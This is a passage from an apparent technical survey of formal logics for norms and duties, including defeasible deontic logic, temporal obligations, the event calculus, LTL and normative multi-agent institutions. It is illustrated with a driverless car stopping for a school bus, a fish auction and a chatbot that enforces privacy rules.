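In standard defeasible logic, the ambiguity stops at *signal*. This is called ambiguity blocking, and it follows from the proof condition above:

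1. Rules c1 and c2 both apply and neither outranks the other, so *signal* and "not *signal*" are both unprovable.
2. Rule r1 needs *signal*, so it is inapplicable.
3. Rule m supports O(not *stop*), and its only attacker has just dropped out. The car is obliged to drive on.

The car therefore has a duty to pass a bus even though one of its two cameras has detected flashing lights. The stronger rule did not apply because its condition was in doubt, so the weaker rule prevailed.

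The alternative is ambiguity propagation. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, obtain it by changing one clause. *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, a 2017 paper by Governatori and Maher, puts the difference compactly: under blocking, the conditions of an attacking rule must be proved, while under propagation *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) requires only that they be *supported*. A statement is supported if a chain of rules leads to it and no applicable stronger rule defeats any step. The cameras now produce a different result:

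1. *Signal* is still unprovable, so r1 cannot establish O(*stop*).
2. *Signal* is supported, however, because c1 leads to it and c2 is not stronger than c1. That is enough for r1 to attack m.
3. Rule m does not outrank r1, so O(not *stop*) fails too. The car has neither duty.

Governatori and Rotolo extend both methods to obligations, and their conditions give the same results once one definition is corrected. As printed, their definition for propagation lets a rule defeat an attacker that does not outrank it. Two opposed duties of equal rank would then defeat each other's attacks, and both would hold. The framework by Antoniou and colleagues avoids this by requiring the defending rule to be strictly stronger than the attacker.

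Every conclusion that holds under propagation also holds under blocking, but some hold only under blocking. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that propagation may be preferable when wrong conclusions have serious consequences, because it yields fewer of them. For a car, however, fewer conclusions are not always safer. A planner that treats the absence of a duty to stop as freedom to continue will pass the bus under either method. If the default were instead to stop, with a stronger rule requiring the car to move once "not *signal*" was proved, blocking would make the car stop, while propagation would again yield no duty. The default its designers chose therefore affects what the car does when its cameras disagree at least as much as the choice between blocking and propagation.

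A legal example from Governatori and Rotolo suggests that a single method may not be enough even for one case. Two equally strong pieces of evidence conflict on whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. Under blocking, responsibility is unproved, so the presumption of innocence correctly leads to a finding of not guilty. But if the law compensates people who were wrongly accused, the defendant also gets compensation, although the evidence never showed that the accusation was wrong. Under propagation, neither the compensation nor the finding of not guilty follows.

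Their solution is to label individual conditions with the standard of proof they require. The car's designers could likewise write a rule that requires the car to stop whenever *signal* is supported, even if it isn't proved. If that rule outranks m, one camera's detection is enough to make the car stop, unless a stronger rule discredits that camera. The designers then have to accept that the car will sometimes stop for buses whose lights are off.

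### Two recent alternatives

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) puts exceptions inside the rules. Each norm has sets of formulas, called control sets, that specify what must or must not follow from the agent's premises for the norm to apply. One example is the religious norm that men ought to wear tefillin when they pray, unless it is nighttime. The bus rule would similarly become "if *signal*, then *stop*, unless *divided*". This needs no ranking between r1 and r2, but adding an exception requires changing the original rule's control sets.

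They also reject the skeptical approach of defeasible logic, which drops both sides of an unresolved conflict. They argue that it excludes viable obligations too early. Their logic is credulous, meaning it accepts any conclusion reached by at least one consistent way of applying the rules. For the ambulance at the park gate, one way of applying the rules produces a duty to enter and another produces a duty to stay out. The crew can see both options but still has to choose between them.

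*Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (Casini, Meyer and colleagues, July 2026) presents an algorithm that ranks norms so a programmer doesn't have to. It builds on description logics, which are languages for describing classes of things and how they relate. In the paper's example, PhD students ought not to pay taxes, but PhD students who work ought to. The algorithm finds that working PhD students are an exceptional class, because they cannot satisfy all the general norms, and gives their norms a higher rank, so the more specific norm prevails. The computation stays in the same complexity class as ordinary reasoning in the underlying description logic, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

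This automates the maxim about specific rules, but not the maxims about later rules and higher authority, because a norm's content does not reveal its date or its author's authority. Like the logics that rank worlds, the algorithm also treats a lawful exception like a violation. For example, it marks a signalling bus on a divided highway as exceptional in the same sense as a killing. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this problem by ranking the rules instead.

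### The objection to hand-set priorities

The main objection to defeasible deontic logic is that the superiority relation hides the hardest judgment, which is usually deciding which of two conflicting norms should prevail. The programmer makes that judgment before writing "r2 > r1", and the logic then applies it.

An example from Governatori and colleagues illustrates the concern. The Italian constitution guarantees equal treatment but also calls for the removal of obstacles to equality, so a public employer may be permitted to favor women and to favor disabled people. If a disabled man and a non-disabled woman apply for the last job, the employer can't favor both. Governatori and colleagues propose balancing the two options on the facts of the case and then writing the preferred one first in the rule. The difficulty lies in this balancing, which happens before the logic is applied.

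The ranking between two rules is also the same in every case where both apply. If an exception should prevail in daylight but not in fog, the programmer has to anticipate fog, split the exception into two rules, and rank them separately.

Supporters can reply that every method needs this judgment, and that a written ranking at least lets other people find it. If a car drives past a bus on the far side of a median, an investigator can trace the decision to r2 > r1, dispute that line and change it without changing any other rule. In a neural network trained on examples of driving, the same priority would be spread over many numerical weights. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the rules themselves in *Explainability by design*. They point out that every such rule set is based on a mapping from legal text, and that this mapping implicitly contains an explanation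 of the encoded text. They propose a method of legal coding that starts from a fragment of that text.

The reply is convincing for conflicts the programmer foresaw, if someone also records the reason for each entry. It is weaker for conflicts nobody foresaw, because a missing entry leaves no line to inspect and can cancel a duty without anyone noticing. The reply also depends on the disagreement being about norms. A programmer could resolve the conflict between the cameras by writing c1 > c2, but that would be a claim about which camera makes fewer mistakes, which no statute or legal maxim can support.

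## How can a formal rule say when a duty starts and ends?

Defeasible deontic logic derives an agent's duties from the facts at one moment. But a driver who has stopped for a school bus must also stay stopped until released. A rule for this has to refer to a *trace*, a sequence of states in the order they occur. Each state lists what is true at that point, for example that the red lights are flashing and the car is still moving.

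### Requirement, trigger and deadline

Researchers who check whether companies' procedures follow the law have worked out a compact notation for duties that last. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, write an obligation as

O⟨r, t, d⟩

where r is the requirement, t is the trigger and d is the deadline. The trigger is the activation condition, and the deadline closes the interval in which the obligation is in force. How an agent meets the obligation depends on its type:

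- An *achievement obligation* requires r to be true at least once before the deadline. If the trigger occurs in state i, there must be a state j, at i or later, where r is true, and d must not be true in any state from i up to j − 1.
- A *maintenance obligation* requires r to be true for as long as the duty is in force. There must be a state j, at i or later, where d is true, and r must be true in every state from i to j inclusive.
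- A *punctual obligation* is in force in a single state, and r must be true in that state.

Punctual obligations come from *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014), which illustrates all three types with an Australian code for telephone companies. A company that receives a complaint by phone must acknowledge it immediately, which is a punctual obligation. If the complaint comes by email, the company has two working days to acknowledge it, which is an achievement obligation. While a complaint about a disputed amount is unresolved, the company may not take credit action over that amount. This is a maintenance obligation, as prohibitions often are.

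Governatori adds two distinctions. An agent can meet a *preemptive* obligation before it comes into force. The duty to acknowledge a complaint is not preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint that hasn't arrived. A *perdurant* obligation stays in force after the agent violates it. For example, a company that misses the two-day limit has broken the code but still has to acknowledge the complaint.

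### The school bus in seven steps

Suppose a car is following a school bus on an undivided road. The bus has amber lights, red lights, and a stop sign on a folding arm.

| Step | What happens | Is the duty in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car cruises behind the bus | No |
| 2 | The bus slows down with its amber lights flashing | No |
| 3 | The bus stands to let children on, its red lights flash and its arm swings out | Yes, from here |
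| 4 | The car stops behind the bus | Yes |
| 5 | Other cars pass the bus | Yes |
| 6 | The arm folds in, but the red lights still flash | Yes |
| 7 | The red lights go off | No, it ends here |

The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), in *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018), describes the visual signal as "either flashing red lights or a stop sign". The amber lights in step 2 therefore do not start the duty, and folding the arm in step 6 does not end it. The drivers in step 5 are breaking the law, but this is not one of the three termination conditions, so it does not release other drivers from the duty.

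Now suppose a programmer encodes "stop" as an achievement obligation. The requirement is that the car is halted, the trigger is that the red lights come on while the bus is standing, and the deadline is *released*. The car halts in step 4, which makes the requirement true once and fulfills the obligation. In step 5 the car follows the others past the children, and by the definition it has complied. Under a maintenance obligation with the same three parts, leaving in step 5 is a violation, because the requirement has to stay true until step 7. (This is an illustration of the logic. It is not a diagnosis of any company's software.)

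The maintenance version is also flawed, because the car is still rolling in step 3 and so violates the obligation in the first state, however well it brakes. The Texas Transportation Code avoids this problem by separating the duty to stop from the ban on proceeding. The duty to stop is an achievement obligation whose deadline is the moment the car reaches the bus. The ban is a maintenance obligation, which a programmer can start when the car halts.

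Small changes to the trigger can also change which behavior complies. A later paper, *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022), starts a new interval in every state where the trigger is true. Under that definition, if the programmer writes "the red lights are on" instead of "the red lights come on", the achievement obligation starts again in steps 4, 5 and 6. A car that leaves for good in step 5 then violates the obligation, but a car that halts in step 4, creeps forward in step 5 and halts again in step 6 still complies.

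A single deadline also cannot distinguish "too late" from "no longer necessary". Suppose the red lights go off while the car is 100 meters away, and the car lawfully drives past the bus without halting. The definition yields a violation whether the deadline is *released* or "the car reaches the bus", because either deadline arrives without a halt. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, list six components of a norm: an activation condition, a deactivation condition, a condition for fulfillment or violation, a deadline, a repair and a punishment. Because the deactivation condition and the deadline are separate, a programmer can write that the end of the signal cancels the duty to stop, while reaching the bus without stopping violates it.

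### The life cycle of a duty

A program that monitors duties over time needs a label for the state each one is in:

- Inactive: the activation condition has not been true yet.
- Active: the duty is in force now.
- Fulfilled: the agent has done what the duty requires.
- Violated: the agent has failed to do it.
- Expired: the deadline has passed.

GUCON, a framework for rules about how people may use data, is a current implementation of such labels. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) extended it with start times and deadlines. The program takes a set of rules, a database of facts and time-stamped events, and a moment in time, and reports the state of every duty at that moment. It also labels an active duty "not satisfied" if the agent has not yet performed it.

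In Akaichi and colleagues' example, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of discharge. The patient leaves at 10:30 on July 20, 2025, so the deadline is 22:30, and the doctor signs at 12:30. At 10:00 the next morning, the program labels the duty both fulfilled and expired. Because both labels can apply at once, a program that stored only one per duty would lose information. In their tests, the program's running time grew linearly from 5 to 21 rules and from about 100,000 to a million database statements.

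The exact definition of a violation matters when a duty is performed late. Under Akaichi and colleagues' written definition, a duty is violated only if the deadline has passed and the database has no record of the act, so there is no violation if the doctor signs late, at 23:00. Their algorithm also checks the time of the act and marks the duty as violated. The algorithm gives the better answer, because under the written definition anyone could erase a violation by acting late.

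GUCON would fit the bus rule poorly. An agent meets every GUCON duty by acting once within a time window, which works for signing a report but not for staying stopped. A GUCON duty also can't be violated unless it has a deadline, and an approaching driver can't know when the lights will go off.

Duties can also recur, as when a driver meets three school buses in one morning or a tenant owes rent every month. Mellema and Dignum point out that an earlier temporal definition could not handle rent, because it ruled out any violation after the tenant had paid once. Another system creates a separate instance of a norm for each occasion, but an instance cannot become active again after a violation, so the program has to create a new one. Mellema and Dignum instead record the norm, the agent and the time with each violation, so a car that passes two buses has two violations of the same norm.

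### The event calculus

The duty is in force at step 5 of the trace because the red lights came on in step 3 and no termination condition has been met since. *A logic-based calculus of events* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1986) introduced a formalism for this kind of reasoning. Its main notion is the *fluent*, anything whose value can change over time, such as "the car has a duty to wait". Once an event initiates a fluent, the fluent persists until another event terminates it.

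Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents a simplified version built from these statements:

- Happens(a, t): event a occurs at time t.
- Initiates(a, f, t): if a occurs at t, fluent f starts to hold.
- Terminates(a, f, t): if a occurs at t, f ceases to hold.
- Clipped(t1, f, t2): some event between t1 and t2 terminates f.
- HoldsAt(f, t): f holds at time t.

The central axiom connects them:

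HoldsAt(f, t2) ← Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2)

For the bus, a programmer writes that "red lights come on" initiates the duty if the bus is standing for children on an undivided road. Three more statements list "lights go off", "bus moves off" and "driver waves" as events that each terminate it. The record of events contains "red lights come on" at time 3 and "lights go off" at time 7. By the axiom, the duty holds at time 5 because an event has initiated it and nothing has terminated it yet. The passing cars and the folding arm are events too, but they appear in no Terminates statement, so they change nothing.

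Under this axiom, a fluent does not yet hold at the instant of the event that initiates it, but it still holds at the instant of the event that terminates it. The difference is negligible for a driver. But if an airline allows refunds only before departure, a permission terminated by the departure still holds at the exact departure time, unless someone adjusts the rule.

Persistence is a solution to the *frame problem*, which is how to describe what events change without also listing everything they leave alone. Shanahan solves it by assuming by default that events have only their stated effects and that only the recorded events occur. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) extends this approach to fluents with numerical values. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap's *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (2026) applies it to duties in a related formalism, where a situation is the sequence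 of actions performed so far. In the paper's example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to have it locked. The paper shows that an obligation remains in later situations unless something explicitly stops it.

The program can reach a false conclusion because it assumes that no unrecorded events occur. Suppose a truck blocks the car's camera in step 7, so the program never records "lights go off". At time 20, the program validly infers from the axiom that the duty still holds, so the car keeps waiting behind the bus even though the lights are off and the duty has ended. The bus moving away also ends the duty, so the program can still correct the error if it detects that event. A rule with only one terminating event has no such backup. If a city revokes a building permit and the notice never reaches a construction robot's program, the program still infers that the robot has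 permission, and the robot keeps entering the site.

Shanahan's full version can express doubt through a statement called Releases, which suspends persistence for a fluent. In one example, someone loads a gun, spins the cylinder and shoots. The spin releases the fluent "loaded", so the axioms no longer determine whether the victim survives. A programmer could likewise let "a truck blocks the view" release *signal*. The program then draws no conclusion instead of a false one, but the designers still have to decide what the car does in the meantime.

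Adding probabilities helps less than one might expect. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (2012) describes a system that recognizes activities in video. A woman sets down a suitcase and walks away at frame 11, then picks it up at frame 20. The system detects each event with a probability of 0.6. Between the two events, the probability that the suitcase has been left stays at 0.6. This is above the chosen threshold of 0.5, so every frame counts as a recognition. If the two detections are independent, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after she picks it up. If the system misses the second event, the probability stays at 0.6 however much time passes, although most people would want to check again after an hour.

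### Linear temporal logic

The event calculus derives what holds at each time from a record of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977, describes whole traces instead. Its formulas combine ordinary logic with temporal operators:

- X p: p is true in the next state.
- F p: p is true eventually, meaning now or in some later state. (F does not mean "forbidden" here.)
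- G p: p is true now and in every later state.
- p U q: p is true until q is, and q does become true.
- p W q: the same, except that q may never become true, in which case p stays true forever.

The ban on passing the bus fits in one line:

G((signal ∧ stopped ∧ ¬divided) → (¬pass W released))

In words, whenever a bus is stopped for children with its signal on and the road is undivided, the car does not pass until released. A car that leaves in step 5 makes the formula false. W is better than U here because the bus might break down with its lights on and never release the car. With U, the formula would then be false even if the car waited forever. The duty to stop needs a separate formula.

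The strongest argument for LTL is its record in verification. A *model checker* is a program that searches the possible runs of a system model for one that makes a formula false. Engineers could use one to test the design of a driving planner against the bus formula before the planner is used on the road. Edmund Clarke, E. Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for turning model checking into a method that hardware and software companies widely use. Researchers also convert LTL formulas into automata, simple state machines that can help train agents.

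### The Privacy Act paradox

A formula about traces says what happens, whereas a norm says what ought to happen. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this difference makes LTL doubtful as a language for norms. His example is a fictional Privacy Act modeled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information, except on a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defense against the illegal collection.
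3. Nobody may collect medical information, unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The act's definitions of personal and medical information do not overlap. An organization with no court order collects both kinds at time 1. It then realizes its mistake and destroys the personal information at time 2 without looking at it. Under section 2, the destruction makes up for the first offense. But the organization never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 still forbade it to collect medical information, and nothing makes up for having collected it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

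In the LTL version of the act, A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori translates "A is forbidden" as G¬A, which means that A never happens. If permission is the absence of a prohibition, "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A. This is equivalent to FA, which means that A happens at some time.

A direct translation of section 2 fails because its condition can never be met. It would require B when G¬A ("A never happens") and A ("A happens now") are both true, which is impossible. In deontic logic, a ban stays in force when someone breaks it, whereas G¬A becomes false if A happens. Governatori therefore adds a temporal version of the compensation operator ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at that time or later.

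He calls a course of action compliant if it makes all the formulas true. At time 1, the results are:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Value at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, A is forbidden, and B makes up for a violation | True: A happens, then B |
| C → FA | With a court order, A is permitted | True: there is no court order |
| G¬A → G¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D | True: A happens, so G¬A is false |
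| FA → FD | If A is permitted, so is D | True: A and D both happen |

All four formulas are also true at every other time, so the organization counts as compliant. The fault is in the last two rows. Because FA only means that A happens, the illegal collection of personal information makes "A is permitted" true. It also makes "A is forbidden" false, so breaking the law removes the ban on collecting medical information.

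Governatori writes that the example defeats "a particular formalisation based on LTL" but does not show that LTL itself cannot represent the act. Someone could list every lawful trace and construct formulas that fit them. He considers this useless because people would already have worked out which norms apply and when, and a check against formulas built from lawful traces would always succeed. The paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. He conjectures that it affects any logic that counts something as permitted if it is true in at least one state that is in some sense legal, because a state with a compensated violation is legal in that sense.

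The formula G(¬C → ¬D), which bans collecting medical information whenever there is no court order, gives the right answer for this trace. But to write it, a programmer has to notice that a court order is the act's only source of permission. Finding the sources of permission is most of the work of formalizing a statute with hundreds of sections.

A more general remedy is to represent what happens separately from what is required. Governatori's definitions for checking business processes use one function, State, for what is true after each task, and another, Force, for the obligations in force at that point. A program could compute Force with defeasible deontic logic. With no court order, the ban on A stays in Force at time 1 even though A is in State. A is therefore not permitted, so the ban on D stays in Force too, and collecting the medical information is a violation. Temporal logic can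 still describe the traces, and the checker can still search them, but a different logic determines which duties are in force.

### How hard is it to check compliance?

A program can easily check one finished trace by going through its states in order. It is harder to prove in advance that every possible run of a procedure complies, which Colombo Tosatto and colleagues call *full compliance*. A procedure with 30 independent either-or choices has more than a billion runs.

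In the 2020 paper, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that a program can establish full compliance in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Their method looks for a run that violates an obligation by examining the smallest parts of the procedure and combining the results, without listing the runs. The proof covers any number of conditional obligations, but each requirement, trigger and deadline must be a *literal* (a single atom or its negation).

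In the 2022 paper, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues drop that restriction and allow formulas that combine atoms with "and", "or" and "not". The problem is then coNP-complete, which puts it in a class for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. This is true even for one obligation that is always in force. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning true whatever the values of its atoms:

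1. For each atom in the formula, build a step in which the procedure makes the atom either true or false.
2. Put these steps in a row, so that the runs together cover every combination of values.
3. Impose one maintenance obligation, that the formula is true throughout.

Every run complies if and only if the formula is a tautology. A fast method for checking full compliance would therefore also be a fast method for recognizing tautologies, a coNP-complete problem.

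The two results differ because of the use of formulas, not the number of obligations or their conditions. With literals, a program only has to find the tasks that set the relevant atom, whereas the value of a formula can depend on many earlier tasks together. The activation condition of the bus rule, *signal* and *stopped* and not *divided*, is a formula. A programmer could replace it with a single atom, as *released* already does for three different events, but another part of the system would then have to work out that atom's value in every state.

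An agent looking for a lawful plan must instead determine whether at least one run complies. This problem is NP-complete when there are several obligations, even if they are always in force and contain only literals, so it also has no known fast algorithm. Both papers also assume that a procedure has no loops, so each task occurs at most once per run. That assumption may hold for handling a single refund, but not for a car that repeats the same route past school buses every morning.

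## How do systems of many agents keep track of which norms apply?

One agent's duties often depend on what another agent has done. For example, a buyer owes payment because a seller delivered. If each side keeps its own list of duties, the lists can disagree. In a *normative multi-agent system*, where programs or people interact under explicit norms, designers usually provide a shared *institution*, which is software that records events and works out how they affect everyone's duties. Its record is called the *normative state* and typically covers who has which role, which duties are in force and who has violated one.

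This suits open systems, where different companies build the agents and can't inspect each other's code, because the institution only has to record what each agent did, not its reasons for doing it.

*Norm Defeasibility in an Institutional Normative Framework* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2008) gives a compact version for business contracts. Its normative state has five kinds of entry: facts that agents have brought about, times that have passed, obligations with deadlines, fulfilments, and violations. Norms add the obligations, and separate "institutional rules" maintain the rest.

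### One update cycle

In their example, several companies share a supply agreement, and software agents named Tom, Jim and Sam trade under it. Suppose Tom orders five units from Jim at a price of 1 each. A full cycle could run as follows:

1. The institution observes an event. At time 1, Tom sends Jim a message asking for five units.
2. It applies constitutive rules. Under this agreement, the message counts as an order.
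3. It creates duties. An order obliges the receiver to deliver and the sender to pay, both within two time units. Jim must therefore deliver by time 3, and Tom must pay 5 by time 3.
4. It ends duties. Jim delivers at time 2, and the institution records a fulfilment.
5. It logs violations. Time 3 arrives with no payment on record, so the institution records that Tom has violated his duty.
6. It applies sanctions. A violation can be the activation condition of another norm, which might now oblige Tom to pay interest.

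In step 5, the institution infers a violation from a missing entry. If Tom paid on time but the bank's confirmation got lost, the institution logs a violation that never happened.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's record keeps every entry. Jim's obligation stays in it after the delivery, alongside the fulfilment, so a program finds the duties in force by looking for obligations with neither a fulfilment nor a violation. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) instead defines the institutional state as the set of currently active duties and powers, which events switch on or off, much as in the event calculus. This state lists the duties in force directly, but an auditor needs a separate history to find out what Jim owed last week.

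### The phases of a fish auction

Phases are easiest to see in an *electronic institution*, a type of normative system in which agents act only by sending messages through the institution's software. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) describes one in full. The institution's basic unit is the *scene*, a structured conversation such as an auction or a payment. A scene is always at one "place", which determines which messages can have an effect. A valid message, or a long enough silence, moves the scene to another place.

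Their main example is a Mediterranean fish market, where the auctioneer calls falling prices until somebody bids. In the simplified version there is one auctioneer, up to 100 buyers and no simultaneous bids:

| Current place | Event | Next place |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The auctioneer offers a box of fish | Bidding |
| Bidding | A buyer with enough credit bids | Winner declaration |
| Bidding | A buyer without enough credit bids | Bidding (the bid has no effect) |
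| Bidding | Nobody bids for 200 milliseconds | Call price |
| Call price | The auctioneer calls a lower price that is still above the reserve | Bidding |
| Call price | The price has reached the reserve and the auctioneer withdraws the box | End |
| Winner declaration | The auctioneer announces the sale and the institution charges the buyer | End |

Suppose a box starts at €100 with a reserve of €60, the price falls in steps of €10, and a buyer has €85 of credit. Nobody bids at €100. At €90 the buyer bids, but the institution discards the bid for lack of credit. At €80 the buyer bids again, and the scene moves to winner declaration. No other bid has any effect after that, although any buyer with enough credit could have made a valid bid until then.

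The sale also changes what the buyer can do after the auction. Buyers can leave the scene for the exit or the accountant's office, but the exit is open only to those who have bought nothing, so this buyer has to go to the accountant first. D'Inverno and colleagues represent the duty to settle the invoice only as this condition on the exit, not as a formula in a deontic language.

In this system, grounding the phase takes almost no work. The agents' messages and the institution's clock move the scene from place to place, so the current phase is always available to the software. A car approaching a school bus cannot ground the phase this way, because the bus does not send messages through a shared institution.

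### Contracts that override their background

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira represent situations as nested *contexts*. The outermost context contains general norms for all contracts of a certain type. Each new contract creates an inner context that inherits these norms, so the parties specify only what they want to change. When the same facts activate an inner and an outer norm, the institution applies only the inner one in that case.

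The supply agreement makes two changes to the general norm that delivery and payment are both due within two time units. If Jim receives an order for more than 99 units, he has five time units to deliver. An order for 100 units at time 1 therefore moves his deadline from 3 to 6, while the buyer must still pay by 3. Sam, who has a stronger position in the group, pays only after receiving the goods.

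Sam's privilege gives the contract two phases. At time 1, Sam orders five units from Tom. The inner norm defeats the general one, so Tom must deliver by time 3 and Sam owes nothing yet. When Tom delivers at time 2, he fulfils his obligation, which activates another norm requiring Sam to pay 5 by time 4. Here the transition is recorded in the normative state, where any agent can check it.

The payment norm depends on Tom fulfilling his duty, not on the delivery itself. If the institutional rules record a late delivery only as a violation, Sam gets the goods but never owes anything under this norm. The contract would need another norm to make Sam pay for late goods.

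The two changes also interfere with each other. Suppose Sam orders 100 units from Jim at time 1. Both inner norms apply and defeat the general norm, but by the definitions neither defeats the other, because they belong to the same context. Jim then has two delivery deadlines, 3 and 6, and Sam has to pay by time 3 after all. Nesting resolves conflicts between levels, but drafters still have to rank or rewrite conflicting norms within the same level.

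Letting the inner context's norms prevail resembles the maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one, but it reverses the maxim that a higher authority's rule overrides a lower one's. This suits a supply contract, whose background norms exist to fill gaps. It would be dangerous for traffic law, since a delivery company could sign a contract that exempted its cars from stopping for school buses. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira leave to future work the treatment of norms that no contract can override.

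### Preventing violations or punishing them

The fish market's software makes it impossible to bid out of turn. Researchers call this *regimentation*. Under *enforcement*, agents can break a norm and the institution responds afterwards, for instance with a fine. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) explains that regimentation works only for acts that pass through the system's own software. A bank can program its accounts so that none is ever overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a check for more than the account holds.

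For a norm that switches on and off, the system also has to know whether the norm is in force. An airline's booking program can enforce the rule that refunds end at departure by refusing late requests, because it issues the refunds and has the departure record. A state can't block human drivers from passing a signalling school bus, so it has to rely on fines. The maker of a driverless car controls the car's planner and could block every plan that passes a signalling bus, but the block would depend on what the cameras detect.

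When the phase is wrong, a mistaken fine can be refunded, but a mistaken block stops a lawful act at the time, and the agent may have no way around it. The fish market specification accidentally illustrates the problem with blocking. As printed, it lets the auctioneer announce a sale only if the price is at or below the reserve, which is the condition for withdrawing a box. Under that rule, the €80 sale could never go through. The scene would stay at winner declaration, and all the buyers would be stuck there because they can leave only at the end of an auction. With enforcement, the same mistake would have produced a false violation that someone could correct.

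Enforcement has two disadvantages. The sanction comes after the harm, which is a strong reason to prefer prevention when a child could be hit, and the institution has to notice violations. Noriega and colleagues point out that agents often have an interest in publicizing that they have met an obligation, while detecting breaches of a prohibition takes much more pervasive monitoring. The second half of the bus rule, which forbids proceeding, is therefore harder to police than a duty to file a report.

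The choice matters more as agents make more decisions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that automated building-code checks examine a design once, before construction, but autonomous agents that make daily decisions need continuous checks on their behavior.

### How agents handle conflicting norms

An agent also has to account for norms when it plans. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of software assistants in a flood. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area until the area is safe again. The assistant rules out only the destinations that are unsafe now, whereas some earlier designs would have dropped the whole evacuation plan. If no plan that obeys the norms reaches the goal, the assistant can break norms selectively, starting from its estimate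 of each plan's worth.

Other conflicts arise because people keep changing their instructions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, treat each instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants and work out which parts still stand. Their method depends on how norms spread from one action to related ones:

- An obligation spreads to more general actions. Someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection.
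- A prohibition spreads to more specific actions. Someone who may not cook may not cook vegetables.

Suppose a woman tells her brother "You must cook on Monday" and also "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning". He can obey both by cooking something else, because the duty to cook does not include a duty to cook vegetables. Programmers of multi-agent systems often settle such cases by preferring the more specific norm, but Olson and colleagues call this strategy a red herring because the two instructions don't conflict. The prohibition holds whichever instruction came first.

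When instructions actually contradict each other, the later one takes precedence. If "You cannot cook vegetables" is followed by "You must help cook these vegetables", the second instruction creates an exception, and other ways of cooking vegetables remain forbidden. If the order is reversed, the general ban cancels the earlier duty completely. A program that always gave priority to the specific norm would wrongly keep the duty in the second case.

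This argument covers specific actions, but many exceptions, including the one for separate roadways, concern specific circumstances. Suppose a fleet manager tells a driverless car that stopping for school buses is optional on divided highways, and an hour later says "You must stop for school buses". Both instructions concern the same action, so under the calculus the later one takes precedence, and the car must stop on divided highways too. The manager may have meant that, or may have been repeating the general rule with the exception still in mind. Lawyers reading a statute would normally keep the exception. Olson and colleagues give priority to the latest instruction because they model one person's changing wishes, and they contrast this with legal theories that treat norms as an unordered set.

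### Norms as guards on plans

The same researchers have since built a working system, SocialBot, described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026). SocialBot chats with people in Microsoft Teams and remembers their likes and dislikes. Users can also tell it who may learn what. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot finds the answer in its records and then checks whether Karli's instructions so far permit sharing it with Jan. If it can't prove that they do, it replies that it can't say.

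The check is a precondition of the plan, so a new instruction takes effect the next time someone asks. Such a program needs a default for cases nobody has mentioned. SocialBot forbids sharing unless it is permitted, while Olson and colleagues suggest permitting harmless acts such as walking unless they are forbidden. Under SocialBot's default, a later prohibition overrides a permission entirely if it is at least as broad. A prohibition that is narrower or only partly overlaps the permission overrides it where the two overlap, regardless of which came first.

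Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, and it answered correctly in all of them. They built the dialogues to cover every combination of conflict types, preferences, instructions and questions in this domain. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say".

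The result is good evidence that the program follows its own rules and parses these sentences. It is weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because Olson and colleagues supplied the correct answers themselves. A real Plato might have meant the remark about juice as an exception for everyone, including Socrates. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that the test covered only one action, sharing preferences, and that the system can't weigh one person's norms against another's.

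Guards can block a plan but never start one, so SocialBot treats "you must share" as "you may share". A car built the same way would treat the duty to stop for a bus as permission to stop.

SocialBot's test also changed only the instructions and kept the facts the same. In another example, Karli allows the program to tell her husband about her prescriptions. If she divorces and nobody updates the database, the guard still lets the information through.

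### Telling kinds of disobedience apart

A record of violations doesn't show why an agent broke a norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish four kinds of intentional violation:

- Direct disobedience: a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time.
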